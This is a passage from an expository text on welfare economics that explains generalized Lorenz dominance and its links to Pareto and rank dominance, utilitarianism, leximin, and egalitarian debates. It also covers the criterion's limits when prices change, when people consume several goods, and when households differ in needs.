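The theorem for equal totals needs only small changes to cover this case. Let $x$ and $y$ be any two lists of $n$ amounts. The following statements are either all true or all false:

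1. $x$ weakly generalized Lorenz-dominates $y$, that is, $S_k(x) \ge S_k(y)$ for every $k$.
2. A finite number of gains, progressive transfers and swaps turns $y$ into $x$, where a gain raises one person's amount and leaves the others alone.
3. $\sum_i u(x_i) \ge \sum_i u(y_i)$ for every increasing concave function $u$.
4. $W(x) \ge W(y)$ for every increasing Schur-concave welfare function $W$.

"Increasing" here means never falling. Gravel (2015) presents the first three statements as equivalent answers to the question of when one distribution is unquestionably better than another.

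To get from the running totals to the steps, suppose that $x$ weakly dominates $y$ and has a total larger by $d$. Giving all of $d$ to the richest person in $y$ changes only the last running total, which then equals the total of $x$. So $x$ weakly Lorenz-dominates the new list and has the same total, and by the earlier theorem, transfers and swaps can turn the new list into $x$. For example, (3, 5, 5) dominates A and has a total of 13. Giving the richest person in A one more unit makes (2, 4, 7), and then that person gives one unit to each of the others.

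The gains can also come after the transfers. Mosler uses an intermediate list that has the same total as $y$ and in which nobody has more than in $x$. In the example, one transfer turns A into the intermediate list B, and a gain of one unit for the middle person then turns B into (3, 5, 5).

Statement 2 implies statement 4 because a gain cannot lower an increasing welfare function, and transfers and swaps cannot lower a Schur-concave one. Statement 4 implies statement 3 because sums of an increasing concave function are a special case of such welfare functions. Statement 3 implies statement 1 because the capped functions $\min(x, t)$ are increasing and concave, and the earlier argument from them to the Lorenz curve did not use equal totals. In terms of poverty, the dominating list's combined shortfall is no larger than the other list's at any poverty line.

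Economists usually credit the result to Shorrocks and Kakwani, who reached it independently, according to Bossert and Dutta's *The measurement of welfare change* (2018). But Trannoy and Weymark trace the fixed-population version to Tomić in 1949, with later versions by Kolm in 1969 and by Rothschild and Stiglitz in 1973. Shorrocks and Kakwani seem to have been the first to apply the criterion to populations of different sizes.

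A different family of welfare functions leads to the same ranking. A *generalized Gini* welfare function weights amounts by rank, as the Gini coefficient's does, but allows any positive weights that fall at each step up from the poorest person. It equals a sum of running totals,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k x_{(k)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (\alpha_k - \alpha_{k+1})\, S_k, \qquad \alpha_{n+1} = 0,$$

in which every coefficient is positive. If no running total is lower in $x$, then no such function has a lower value for $x$. If some running total is lower, weights that put nearly all the emphasis on that point will rank $x$ below $y$. So generalized Lorenz dominance is also the ranking on which all generalized Ginis agree.

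Bossert and Dutta use this family to compare changes in welfare, such as whether welfare rose more in one country than in another. They compare the two countries' gains rank by rank, adding up from the poorest. Only the generalized Ginis are certain to agree on this comparison. If incomes rise from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2) in one country and from (10, 10, 10) to (11, 11, 11) in another, every generalized Gini rises by the same amount in both, while the sum of square roots rises more in the poorer country. Bossert and Dutta conclude that unambiguous comparisons of welfare change are very hard to make.

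#### When the populations differ in size

When populations differ in size, the theorem applies to average utility instead of the sum. Trannoy and Weymark describe a poor country where the average falls slightly, the shares stay the same and the population grows substantially. By the generalized Lorenz criterion, welfare has fallen, no matter how many more people now have lives worth living.

One proposed alternative uses a *critical level*, a utility level at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse. People at the critical level are added to the smaller population until it matches the larger, and then the running totals are compared. For example, the generalized Lorenz criterion ranks two people with 5 each above four people with 4 each. With a critical level of 1, the first list becomes (1, 1, 5, 5), which is dominated by (4, 4, 4, 4). With a critical level of 4.5, it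 becomes (4.5, 4.5, 5, 5), which dominates (4, 4, 4, 4). The critical level makes no difference when the populations are the same size.

### From Pareto dominance to generalized Lorenz dominance

If one list Pareto-dominates another, it also rank-dominates it, and if it rank-dominates it, it also generalized Lorenz-dominates it.

Suppose $x$ Pareto-dominates $y$, and take the $k$ poorest people in $x$. Each has at most $x_{(k)}$ in $x$, and therefore at most $x_{(k)}$ in $y$. At least $k$ of the amounts in $y$ are then no larger than $x_{(k)}$, so $y_{(k)} \le x_{(k)}$. This is true at every rank, and the inequality is strict at some rank because $x$ has the larger total. Hence $x$ rank-dominates $y$.

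Adding up these inequalities from the lowest rank gives $S_k(x) \ge S_k(y)$ for every $k$. The running total for $x$ is strictly larger from the first rank where the amounts differ, so $x$ also generalized Lorenz-dominates $y$.

Neither implication works in reverse. G = (4, 2, 7) rank-dominates A = (2, 4, 6) because its sorted form is (2, 4, 7), but it does not Pareto-dominate A because the second person falls from 4 to 2. B = (3, 4, 5) generalized Lorenz-dominates A but doesn't rank-dominate it, because its richest person has 5 instead of 6.

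Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, shows that one list weakly rank-dominates another exactly when the sum of $u$ is at least as high for every increasing function $u$, concave or not. One direction is immediate. For the other, suppose that $x_{(j)} < y_{(j)}$ at some rank $j$, and let $u$ be 0 below $y_{(j)}$ and 1 from there upwards. The sum then counts the people who have at least $y_{(j)}$. There are at least $n - j + 1$ of them in $y$ and at most $n - j$ in $x$, so the sum is higher for $y$.

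The proof also shows that one distribution rank-dominates another only if it has no more poor people at every poverty line. Generalized Lorenz dominance requires only that the combined shortfall of the poor be no larger at every line. With a line at 5.5, all three people in B are poor and only two in A are, but the combined shortfall is 4.5 in B and 5 in A.

Saposnik was motivated by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. People who assume they will be in the lowest position will compare only the lowest incomes. Saposnik argues that people who think every position equally likely will use rank dominance. If they also dislike risk, their utility functions are concave, and they will agree on the additional pairs that generalized Lorenz dominance ranks.

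Rank dominance and generalized Lorenz dominance, unlike Pareto dominance, depend on comparisons between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) prove in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that even a weak form of rank dominance contradicts the assumption that such comparisons are meaningless.

| Ranking | Principles behind it | Sums that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | gains are improvements | all increasing functions, possibly a different one for each person |
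| Rank dominance | the same, plus anonymity | all increasing functions, the same one for everybody |
| Generalized Lorenz dominance | the same, plus the transfer principle | all increasing concave functions, the same one for everybody |

### The smallest ranking that respects all three principles

Suppose a transitive ranking counts gains and progressive transfers as improvements and swaps as making no difference. Whenever $x$ generalized Lorenz-dominates $y$, the theorem gives a series of such steps from $y$ to $x$. No step makes things worse, and at least one must be a real gain or a real transfer, because swaps alone leave the running totals unchanged. By transitivity, the ranking must place $x$ above $y$. Every transitive ranking that respects the three principles therefore includes every comparison made by generalized Lorenz dominance. Generalized Lorenz dominance is itself such a ranking,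 so it is the smallest one.

*Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* states this result and illustrates it with an example in which a transfer of one unit turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), and a gain of one unit turns that into (11, 11). The article does not list anonymity separately. Its definition of a transfer allows the richer person to hand over the whole gap, which swaps the two amounts. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore has to treat such a transfer as neutral, not as an improvement.

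Every Lorenz-efficient outcome is therefore Pareto-efficient, because any feasible outcome that Pareto-dominated it would also generalized Lorenz-dominate it. By the same argument, every Lorenz-efficient outcome is rank-efficient (no feasible outcome rank-dominates it), and every rank-efficient outcome is Pareto-efficient.

The number of outcomes the stronger criterion removes depends on the problem. The same article gives an example in which rewards of 1, 2, 4 and so on must each go to one of two objectives. With ten rewards there are 1,024 possible results, from (0, 1023) to (1023, 0). All are Pareto-efficient, but only (511, 512) and (512, 511) are Lorenz-efficient. In a variant, each extra unit for the objective with less takes two units from the other. Every step towards equality then raises the smaller amount and lowers the total, so all 512 results are Lorenz-efficient.

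*On evaluating income distributions* (Saposnik, 1983) shows that every Pareto-efficient distribution is also rank-efficient, so that anonymity alone rules out none of them, if and only if the set of attainable distributions has a kind of symmetry, which Saposnik calls equal opportunity. Suppose the only attainable incomes for two people are (5, 3) and (2, 4). Both are Pareto-efficient, but (5, 3) rank-dominates (2, 4). If (3, 5) is attainable too, it Pareto-dominates (2, 4), and the two criteria select the same distributions.

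These results are about amounts of a single quantity. Trannoy and Fleurbaey ask whether the Pareto principle and Lorenz dominance are compatible when people consume several goods, a case where the two can conflict again.

Moore argues in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* that the criterion's concern for equality is very weak, because it never contradicts a ranking by mean income that uses the Gini coefficient only to break ties. The premise is true because a dominating list has at least as high a mean and, if the means are equal, no higher a Gini. But the criterion never contradicts leximin either, so one could equally conclude that its concern for the total is weak. A list can dominate another only if neither its total nor its lowest amount is smaller.

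Moore's empirical point is stronger. In two international data sets analyzed by John Bishop, John Formby and Paul Thistle, rank dominance ordered about 75–78% of the pairs of income distributions, and generalized Lorenz dominance ordered about 82–84%. Adding the transfer principle therefore ordered only a few more pairs in every hundred, probably because mean incomes differ so much between countries that people in the richer one often have more at every rank.

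### Where utilitarianism and leximin agree and where they split

If $x$ generalized Lorenz-dominates $y$, the utilitarian ranking places $x$ at least as high as $y$, because the last running total is the sum. Leximin places $x$ strictly higher. The running totals are equal until the first rank where the two sorted lists differ, so $x$ must have the larger amount at that rank.

For two people the reverse is also true. The running totals are then the lower amount and the sum, so a list that both rankings place higher also dominates. With three people there is also a running total for the poorest two, and the reverse can fail. Utilitarianism and leximin both rank (2, 2, 100) above C = (1, 5, 6), since 104 is more than 12 and 2 is more than 1. But the poorest two have 4 in total in (2, 2, 100) and 6 in C, so the curves cross. Someone who wants to minimize the total shortfall below 5 would choose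 C, where it is 4 instead of 6.

Kamaga (2018), in *When do utilitarianism and egalitarianism agree on evaluation?*, characterizes the pairs that the two rankings order alike. The characterization uses a strong form of the transfer principle and a second axiom about combining progressive and regressive transfers that preserve people's ranks. C and E = (2, 2, 8) illustrate why the second axiom involves both kinds of transfer. C becomes E if the middle person gives 1 to the poorest and 2 to the richest. The sum is unchanged and leximin ranks E higher, but generalized Lorenz dominance leaves the pair unranked.

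B and F split the two rankings. The utilitarian ranking prefers F, because 18 is more than 12, and leximin prefers B, because 3 is more than 2. Going from F to B, the poorest person gains 1 and the richest loses 7. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare axioms that treat such exchanges differently:

- The transfer principle covers only exchanges in which the poorer person receives exactly what the richer one gives up, so it does not apply here.
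- Peter Hammond's equity axiom counts any gain for the worse-off person as at least no worse, whatever the better-off person loses, as long as the better-off person stays at least as well off as the other. It favors B. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this feature controversial. Leximin satisfies the axiom.
- Under *incremental equity*, moving any amount of utility between two people, in either direction, leaves things equally good. Any list is then as good as the equal list with the same sum, and if gains are also improvements, the result is the utilitarian ranking, which favors F. They doubt that many people would regard this as a principle of equity.

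Utilitarianism and leximin are the two ends of a range of complete rankings. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives this range for positive utilities from continuity and three axioms: people whose utility doesn't change have no influence on the choice, changing everybody's unit by the same factor changes nothing, and progressive transfers never make things worse. The rankings that satisfy these conditions add up $u^p$ for some $0 < p \le 1$, or $\log u$, or $-u^{-q}$ for some positive $q$. The utilitarian ranking is the case $p = 1$, adding logarithms ranks by the product of utilities, and leximin is the limit as $q$ grows. F still wins under the product, by 96 to 60, but B wins with $q = 1$, by −0.78 to −0.83.

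One allocation can rank at least as high as another under every ranking in this range, and higher under some, without dominating it. The sum ranks D = (2, 3, 7) and C equally, and every other ranking in the range places D higher, but the curves of C and D cross, so neither dominates the other.

Moulin's example of an office with five workers shows how much the dominance criteria alone can determine. The office must choose one of six music programs. Workers 1 to 5 get utilities of 10, 6, 6, 5 and 3 from a program they like, and 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0 from one they don't. A different set of workers likes each program, and all six programs are Pareto-efficient.

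| Who likes the program | Sorted utilities | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1, 6, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 8, 18 |
| 1 and 4 | 0, 1, 1, 5, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 7, 17 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0, 1, 3, 6, 6 | 0, 1, 4, 10, 16 |
| 2, 4 and 5, or 3, 4 and 5 | 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 4, 9, 15 |

Rank dominance removes the second and fourth rows, so three of the six programs remain. The transfer principle removes no others. Utilitarianism chooses a program from the first row, and leximin chooses the one for workers 2, 3 and 5. A sum of square roots is only slightly higher for the third row (7.63) than for the first (7.61).

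### Incomes and utilities

How a utilitarian applies the theorem depends on whether the lists contain incomes or utilities. If A and B are incomes, and an extra unit of income adds more to a poorer person's utility than to a richer person's, the utilitarian prefers B. If they are utilities, the utilitarian ranks the two lists equally and does not count a transfer of utility from a happy person to an unhappy one as an improvement.

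In the income case, the utilitarian's agreement depends on assuming that everyone gets the same utility from the same income. The French article *Social dominance egalitarianism and utilitarism* (1999) calls this assumption "common utility". In the utility case, the concave function in the theorem cannot describe how people benefit from money, because the list already consists of utilities. Trannoy and Weymark interpret the function as the evaluator's own aversion to inequality, applied to each person's utility before adding up.

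Dominance in incomes implies dominance in utilities for any common increasing concave utility function, because the composition of two increasing concave functions is also increasing and concave. The converse is false. The incomes (4, 4) and (1, 8) are unranked, since the first has the higher minimum and the second the higher total. With square-root utility they become (2, 2) and (1, 2.83), and the first dominates. Someone who knows the utility function can therefore rank more pairs, but the ranking then depends on having the right function.

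*The Equality Objection*, an essay on a website about utilitarianism, relies on this difference. Critics object that utilitarians would choose an unequal outcome over an equal one with less total well-being. The essay replies by translating well-being into money. The equal outcome gives 1,000 people $13,500 each, while the unequal one gives 500 people $10,000 each and another 500 people $50,000 each. The essay argues that it is then no longer obvious that choosing the unequal outcome is wrong.

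The curves cross here too, because the poorer half has $6.75 million in the equal outcome and $5 million in the unequal one, while the totals are $13.5 million and $30 million. Atkinson's method shows roughly how much inequality aversion it takes to prefer the equal outcome. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the unequal outcome is as good as about $13,900 for everyone, so it still ranks higher. With $\varepsilon = 4$, it is only as good as about $12,600 for everyone, so the equal outcome ranks higher. The essay's reply therefore answers a moderately egalitarian critic but not one who gives the worst-off very strong priority.

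Venkatesh (2025) argues that utilitarianism is a form of egalitarianism, against Bernard Williams's charge that it is "indifferent to issues of justice or equity". The theorem partly supports this view for incomes, since a utilitarian who assumes everyone has the same concave utility function endorses every progressive transfer. But for utilities, the tie between A and B supports Williams.

### The dispute over levelling down

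Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in the 1990s. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that reduces the better-off to the level of everyone else makes the world better in one respect, although it helps nobody. Many people find this absurd. *The Equality Objection* uses the objection to argue that egalitarianism fares no better than utilitarianism.

Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so moving from A to (1, 1, 1) is an improvement in one respect but a much greater loss in others. A generalized Gini can represent this view. With weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, A scores 3.11 and (1, 1, 1) scores 1. F scores 3.78, so it ranks above A despite its higher Gini coefficient. Larry Temkin also questions the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people would think it bad for the wicked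 to fare better than the good, even if changing this benefited nobody.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, not compared with others. They avoid the levelling-down objection because they see nothing good in levelling down, which benefits nobody. Their view corresponds to adding up an increasing concave function of each person's welfare.

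The theorem cannot settle this dispute, because the two views lead to the same dominance ranking. Prioritarians add up concave functions, while an egalitarian might weight people by rank. Requiring all the measures in either family to agree produces generalized Lorenz dominance. *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism* defends the stronger claim that the two theories, though different, can use the same measures of social welfare.

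Particular measures can still differ on whether people unaffected by a choice can change how its options rank. Suppose that two people will have either 4 each or 3 and 6, and a third has 0 either way. The rank-weighted measure above gives 16/9 to (0, 4, 4) and 15/9 to (0, 3, 6), so it ranks 4 each higher. If the third person has 10 instead, it gives 42/9 to (4, 4, 10) and 43/9 to (3, 6, 10), so it ranks 3 and 6 higher. A sum of concave functions cannot reverse in this way, because the third person adds the same term to both options. An egalitarian may welcome the reversal, since the third person's position changes how the other two compare with everyone else, but a prioritarian has no reason to welcome it.

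Some people will also object to ranking F above A, because only the richest person gains. If the gain harms the others, for instance by raising prices or giving the richest person power over them, their welfare in F should be listed as lower, and F may no longer Pareto-dominate A. If they merely resent the gain, the question is whether resentment should count. d'Aspremont and Gevers recommend that the preferences behind a Pareto comparison be self-centered. They imagine co-owners who are entitled to equal shares of what their property produces. If one co-owner is altruistic or antisocial, an unequal division might Pareto-dominate the equal one, but d'Aspremont and Gevers do not think this would make the unequal division acceptable. Someone who follows their advice leaves resentment out of the welfare lists and has to rank F above A.

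## Theorems and counterexamples that limit the criterion: prices, several goods and unequal needs

Shorrocks's theorem lets us infer welfare from running totals of income only if each person's welfare is the same concave function of their own income. In a market, the value of an income also depends on prices, which redistribution can change.

### Trade and prices

Foster and colleagues consider people who receive bundles of goods, trade them at market prices and consume what they end up with. Everyone has the same concave utility function, and a person's income is the market value of the bundle they started with. With three people, a more equal distribution of income doesn't guarantee higher welfare after trade.

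Their example has two goods, $a$ and $b$. A person's consumption gives a score $s = [\tfrac34 a(b+24)]^{1/3}$, and utility is $100s$ when $s$ is at most 6 and $594 + s$ above that. Utility therefore rises quickly to 600 and very slowly afterwards. People with this utility function buy only $a$ until their income is enough to buy 24 units of $b$, and they split any further income evenly between the two goods.

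The first two people each start with 8 units of $a$ and 4 of $b$, and the third starts with 80 and 40. The market clears when the two goods have the same price. The first two people trade their $b$ for $a$ and end up with 12 units of $a$ each, and the third ends up with 72 of $a$ and 48 of $b$.

Suppose that, before trading, the third person gives 0.1 of $a$ and 0.05 of $b$ to the first person, and 7.9 of $a$ and 3.95 of $b$ to the second. Everyone still holds the goods in the ratio of two to one, so the gifts make incomes more equal at any prices. But the receivers spend nearly all of their gifts on $a$, while the third person would have spent only half. Demand for $a$ rises, and a unit of $a$ now costs about 1.14 units of $b$. The first person has a slightly larger share of total income than before, but that income buys only 11.7 units of $a$.

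| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income share before the gift | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Income share after the gift | 8.4% | 16.6% | 75.0% |
| Utility before the gift | 600 | 600 | 610 |
| Utility after the gift | 594 | 601 | 609 |

(Foster and colleagues give the new price as 7/6. At that price the second person would buy some $b$ too, and there would not be enough of it, so the figures here use the price that clears the market. Their conclusion is the same either way.)

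The incomes after the gift Lorenz-dominate the incomes before it, but the utilities before the gift generalized Lorenz-dominate the utilities after it. The gift lowers the poorest person's utility from 600 to 594, the total for the poorest two from 1,200 to about 1,196, and the overall total from about 1,810 to about 1,805. Every increasing Schur-concave welfare function of the utilities therefore ranks the more unequal incomes higher. The criterion still ranks the utilities correctly, and it misleads only someone who treats income shares as shares of welfare.

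The utility function in the example is rather special, since its slope drops by a factor of 100 at one point, and the example says nothing about how often real transfers backfire like this. Foster and colleagues also list cases in which the theorem survives:

- With two people, it holds if each starting allocation leads to only one set of relative prices, because a larger income share then always means higher utility.
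- With any number of people, it holds if tastes are *homothetic*, meaning that rich and poor spend the same fraction of their income on each good. Redistribution then leaves prices alone.
- It is enough that people at every income spend an *extra* unit of income in the same way, provided that everyone buys some of every good. The tastes in the example would meet this condition if the first two people bought any $b$.

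Perfectly equal incomes are also always at least as good as any others, whatever happens to prices.

A more general repair is to value both outcomes at the same prices. The prices at which people chose their consumption in outcome $X$ are also used to value everyone's consumption in another outcome $Y$. If the spending in $X$ generalized Lorenz-dominates the spending in $Y$, then $X$ has higher welfare. Dominance means that each person in $X$ could have afforded some weighted average of the bundles in $Y$, with weights that, summed across people, count each bundle in $Y$ exactly once. Since they chose their own bundle instead, it is at least as good for them as this average. Because utility is concave, the utility of the average bundle is at least the average of the bundles' utilities, with the same weights.

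John Hicks had proposed comparing the real national income of two outcomes by valuing total output at common prices. His comparison is the last of the running totals in the common-price test, and the earlier totals take account of distribution. The common-price test does not rank the outcomes before and after the gift, whereas the comparison of incomes ranked them wrongly. At the old prices, the gift reduces the poorest person's spending from 12 to 11.7 but raises the combined spending of the poorest two from 24 to 34.7, so the curves cross. They also cross at the new prices.

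Foster and colleagues concede that perhaps the only reason to assume identical tastes is that it keeps the analysis manageable.

### Several goods and different tastes

Some goods, such as health, have no market prices, so one may want to compare people's bundles directly. The obvious method is to draw a generalized Lorenz curve for each good and require that none of them be lower, but this test can approve a change that makes welfare less equal. Suppose one person has the bundle (8, 2) and another has (2, 8), and the welfare of each depends on the sum of the two amounts, so each has a total of 10. Moving 3 units of the first good from the first person to the second makes that good equally distributed and leaves the distribution of the second good unchanged, but the totals become 7 and 13.

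Separate curves also fail to show whether the same person is short of every good. The bundles (8, 8) and (2, 2) have the same curves, good by good, as (8, 2) and (2, 8), although in the first case one person has little of either good. Tarroux (2012), in *Appraising two-Dimensional Inequality*, divides the proposals for several goods into those that penalize dispersion and those that penalize correlation between goods. Penalizing correlation makes sense if, say, an extra euro does more for a sick person than for a healthy person with the same income, since it is then better if the poor are not also the sick. In this approach, a transfer of income from a richer to a poorer person is clearly an improvement only if the receiver is also no healthier than the giver.

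Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, use a transfer principle that is hard to object to, because it covers only transfers from a person who has more of some goods than the receiver and no less of any, and who still has at least as much of every good afterwards. This principle is compatible with Pareto dominance if everyone has the same tastes, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that the two conflict if even two people's tastes differ.

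An example with two people shows why. Ann's utility is $2a + b$ and Bob's is $a + 2b$, so she cares more about $a$ and he cares more about $b$. These utilities represent only each person's ranking of bundles, so nobody has to compare Ann's 16 with Bob's 22.

| | Ann's bundle | Bob's bundle | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | (8, 0) | (10, 6) | 16 | 22 |
| Plan 2 | (9, 3) | (9, 3) | 21 | 15 |
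| Plan 3 | (6, 10) | (0, 8) | 22 | 16 |
| Plan 4 | (3, 9) | (3, 9) | 15 | 21 |

In plan 1 Bob has more of both goods than Ann. If he gives her 1 unit of $a$ and 3 of $b$, the result is plan 2, which is at least as good as plan 1 by the transfer principle. Both people prefer plan 3 to plan 2, so plan 3 is better by Pareto dominance. In plan 3 Ann has more of both goods. If she gives Bob 3 units of $a$ and 1 of $b$, the result is plan 4, which is at least as good as plan 3 by the transfer principle. But both people prefer plan 1 to plan 4, so plan 1 is better by Pareto dominance. These four steps form a cycle with two strict improvements, so no transitive ranking is consistent with all of them. The Pareto improvements are large enough that the cycle would remain if the transfers stopped a little short of complete equality.

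Giving one principle priority does not remove the cycle. Suppose Pareto dominance comes first and transfers decide only the pairs it leaves unranked. Pareto dominance does not rank plans 1 and 2, because one person gains and the other loses, so the transfer principle still ranks them.

Plans 1 and 2 use 18 units of $a$ and 6 of $b$ in total, while plans 3 and 4 use 6 and 18. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the conflict disappears with two people and a fixed stock of goods, because Bob would have to go from having more than half of every good to having less than half of every good, and no transfer or Pareto improvement can make that change. With three or more people, the conflict returns even if the stock is fixed.

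Anonymity also fails, and a simpler example shows it. If Ann has (2, 8) and Bob has (8, 2), swapping the bundles raises each person's utility from 12 to 18. Any rule that ignores who holds which bundle treats the two situations as equally good. Rank dominance and generalized Lorenz dominance on bundles therefore have the same problem.

With several goods and different tastes, Pareto dominance no longer implies rank dominance, so the first implication in the one-good chain fails. This failure affects the ordering itself, or at least the ordering applied to bundles. The price example left the ranking of utilities intact, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy try to avoid using comparable utilities.

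The problem comes from the premise that a person with more of everything is better off than someone with less. According to *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey 2006), John Rawls and the economist Amartya Sen both relied on this premise to avoid setting weights for different goods. It compares two people by their bundles alone, while Pareto dominance judges each person's bundle by that person's own tastes.

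#### Two ways out

Adler, in *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, a review of a 2011 book, describes three ways to restrict the transfer principle that are consistent with Pareto dominance. The first covers only transfers that leave the receiver with less than an equal share of the total stock of every good and the giver with more. If the stock is (18, 6), an equal share is (9, 3). A transfer that stops just short of plan 2 qualifies, but one that stops just short of plan 4 does not, because Bob already has far more than 3 units of $b$. The second restriction covers only transfers between people with the same tastes. The third requires that, after the transfer, the receiver's indifference curve (all the bundles that the receiver likes equally well) lie entirely below the giver's. Ann and Bob have different tastes and their curves cross, so neither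 the second nor the third restriction covers any transfer in the example.

Suppose that a ranking accepts transfers between people with the same tastes, treats two plans as equally good if everyone is indifferent between them, and compares plans only by the indifference curves through the bundles in them. Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that such a ranking must give absolute priority to the poorer of two people with the same tastes. It must accept a transfer even if nearly everything is lost on the way, as long as the receiver remains poorer. Generalized Lorenz dominance does not rank the plans in such cases, so someone who wanted to accept only lossless transfers ends up close to leximin. One can avoid this result by rejecting the condition about indifference curves, which Adler regards as contestable. However, a companion theorem gives a similar result without that condition, using the third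 restriction and the condition that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it.

The other way out is to compare people's situations using a single number for each person. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's preferred index is the fraction of the total stock that the person would like as much as their actual bundle. The whole stock of (18, 6) would give Ann a utility of 42 or Bob a utility of 30. Ann's utility of 16 in plan 1 is therefore equivalent to 16/42 = 0.38 of the stock, and Bob's 22 is equivalent to 22/30 = 0.73. The lower index is 0.38 in plan 1, 0.50 in plan 2, 0.52 in plan 3 and 0.36 in plan 4. Leximin on this index ranks plan 3 first, then plans 2, 1 and 4, so it accepts the first transfer and rejects the second. Generalized Lorenz dominance can also be applied to such an index without producing a cycle.

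But the verdict depends on the reference stock. If the stock contains the two goods in equal amounts, the index is proportional to each person's utility in the table. Plans 1 and 3 then tie, and both transfers count as losses. Adler finds this dependence puzzling, since the goods that happen to exist seem relevant to what is feasible, not to what is better. He would prefer a utility scale that allows comparisons between people, but admits there is no agreed way to construct one. A related index, *equivalent income*, also respects each person's preferences. A survey listed on the Paris School of Economics' page *Marc Fleurbaey* attributes the index's small number of applications mainly to its need for detailed data on preferences.

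Fleurbaey and Trannoy still think comparing bundles directly is useful when information about preferences is missing or when using it would be wrong. Many countries have no market for postgraduate education, so nobody knows what people would give up for it. Black markets for kidneys show what poor people would accept for a kidney, but few would want a welfare analysis to rely on that.

### Unequal needs

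A couple needs more money than a single person to live equally well. Atkinson and Bourguignon (1987), in *Income Distribution and Differences in Needs*, note that some people consider differences in needs reason enough to reject any analysis of income inequality. There are two main ways to analyze inequality despite these differences.

The traditional way to compare households with different needs uses an *equivalence scale*, which converts incomes into comparable amounts. If the scale for a couple is 1.5, a couple with an income of 12 lives as well as a single person with 8. But if a single person then gives 1 to the couple, the single person's adjusted income falls by 1 and the couple's rises by only 0.67. Lambert and Ramos, in *Welfare Comparisons*, cite Udo Ebert's solution, which counts the couple as 1.5 people, so that the weighted gain equals the loss.

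It is hard to choose an equivalence scale. Fleurbaey, Hagneré and Trannoy (2001), in *Welfare Comparisons With Bounded Equivalence Scales*, mention a survey that lists thirty-four scales, and the plausible values for a couple range from about 1.2 to 2.

Atkinson and Bourguignon avoid the choice by ranking household types by need without specifying how much their needs differ. Their criterion, *sequential generalized Lorenz dominance*, first compares the incomes of the neediest type alone, then adds the next neediest type and compares the merged group, and so on until everyone is included. One distribution dominates another if its generalized Lorenz curve is nowhere lower at any stage. Incomes are not adjusted for need at any stage.

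Take two couples with incomes of 6 and 12 and two single people with 10 and 14, and consider two possible gifts:

| | Running totals, couples | Running totals, all four |
|---|---|---|
| Original incomes | 6, 18 | 6, 16, 28, 42 |
| The single person with 14 gives 1 to the couple with 12 | 6, 19 | 6, 16, 29, 42 |
| The single person with 10 gives 1 to the couple with 12 | 6, 19 | 6, 15, 28, 42 |

The gift from the single person with 14 passes both stages. The gift from the single person with 10 fails the second, because the poorest two now have 15 instead of 16, so the criterion does not rank it. Whether this second gift narrows the gap between the two households depends on the equivalence scale. With a scale of 1.5, their adjusted incomes go from 10 and 8 to 9 and 8.67, so the gap narrows. With a scale of 1.2, both households had adjusted incomes of 10, so the gift creates a gap.

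Dominance at every stage is equivalent to higher welfare for a large class of welfare functions. These functions sum household utilities that depend on income and type and are increasing and concave in income. At any given income, an extra unit of money must matter more to the needier type, and this difference must shrink as incomes rise. Ebert (2000), in *Sequential Generalized Lorenz Dominance and Transfer Principles*, characterizes the ordering by transfers. A transfer improves the distribution if the recipient has both less income and greater needs than the giver, and a transfer between two households of the same type counts for more if that type is needier.

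The class of functions is so large that the criterion often cannot rank two distributions. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that the class includes functions for which an extra unit of money is as urgent for a couple as for a single person with a tenth of the couple's income. No practitioner would defend such a function, but it alone can prevent the criterion from ranking two distributions.

Lambert and Ramos give an example in which it seems wrong that the criterion gives no ranking. Three couples have incomes of 4, 6 and 8, and three single people have 6 each. Each single person gives 1 to a different couple, and each couple also receives 1 from outside, so the couples end up with 6, 8 and 10 and the single people with 5 each. The couples' curve rises, but the before and after curves for all six households cross twice. Lambert and Ramos therefore also require transfers to matter more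 at lower incomes, both within and between household types, much as the transfer-sensitive indices do for a single population. The resulting test ranks the new distribution higher, but only just, because the accumulated gains and losses cancel exactly at one point.

Fleurbaey and colleagues narrow the class differently, by setting bounds on the scale. If experts agree that a couple needs between 1.3 and 1.7 times the income of a single person, they also agree that a couple with less than 13 is poorer than a single person with 10. A gift of 0.3 from that single person to a couple with 12 is then an improvement at every scale in the range, although the sequential criterion still cannot rank it.

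The two criteria are easiest to compare in terms of poverty. Sequential dominance requires that the couples' total shortfall be no larger at any poverty line, and that the total shortfall of all households be no larger at any line shared by everyone. The bounded criterion uses separate lines for couples and single people, and requires that the total shortfall of all households be no larger whenever the couples' line is between 1.3 and 1.7 times the single people's.

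Checking only the two ends of the range of scales is not enough. Fleurbaey and colleagues construct two distributions with the same mean for ten less needy and ten needier households. The first dominates the second with a scale of 1.2 and with a scale of 1.7, but not with a scale of 1.4. At poverty lines of 1.75 and 2.45, whose ratio is 1.4, the combined shortfall is 6.05 in the first distribution and 5.85 in the second. With nine household types besides the reference type, checking every combination of ten scale values per type would take a billion comparisons, or more than 30 years at one per second. Fleurbaey and colleagues therefore provide an algorithm that works through the household types one by one.

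#### When the mix of households changes

So far both distributions have had the same proportion of each household type. If one country has more couples than another, comparing the two countries requires a judgement about how much better or worse off a couple with 12 is than a single person with 12, as well as how much an extra unit of money matters to each type.

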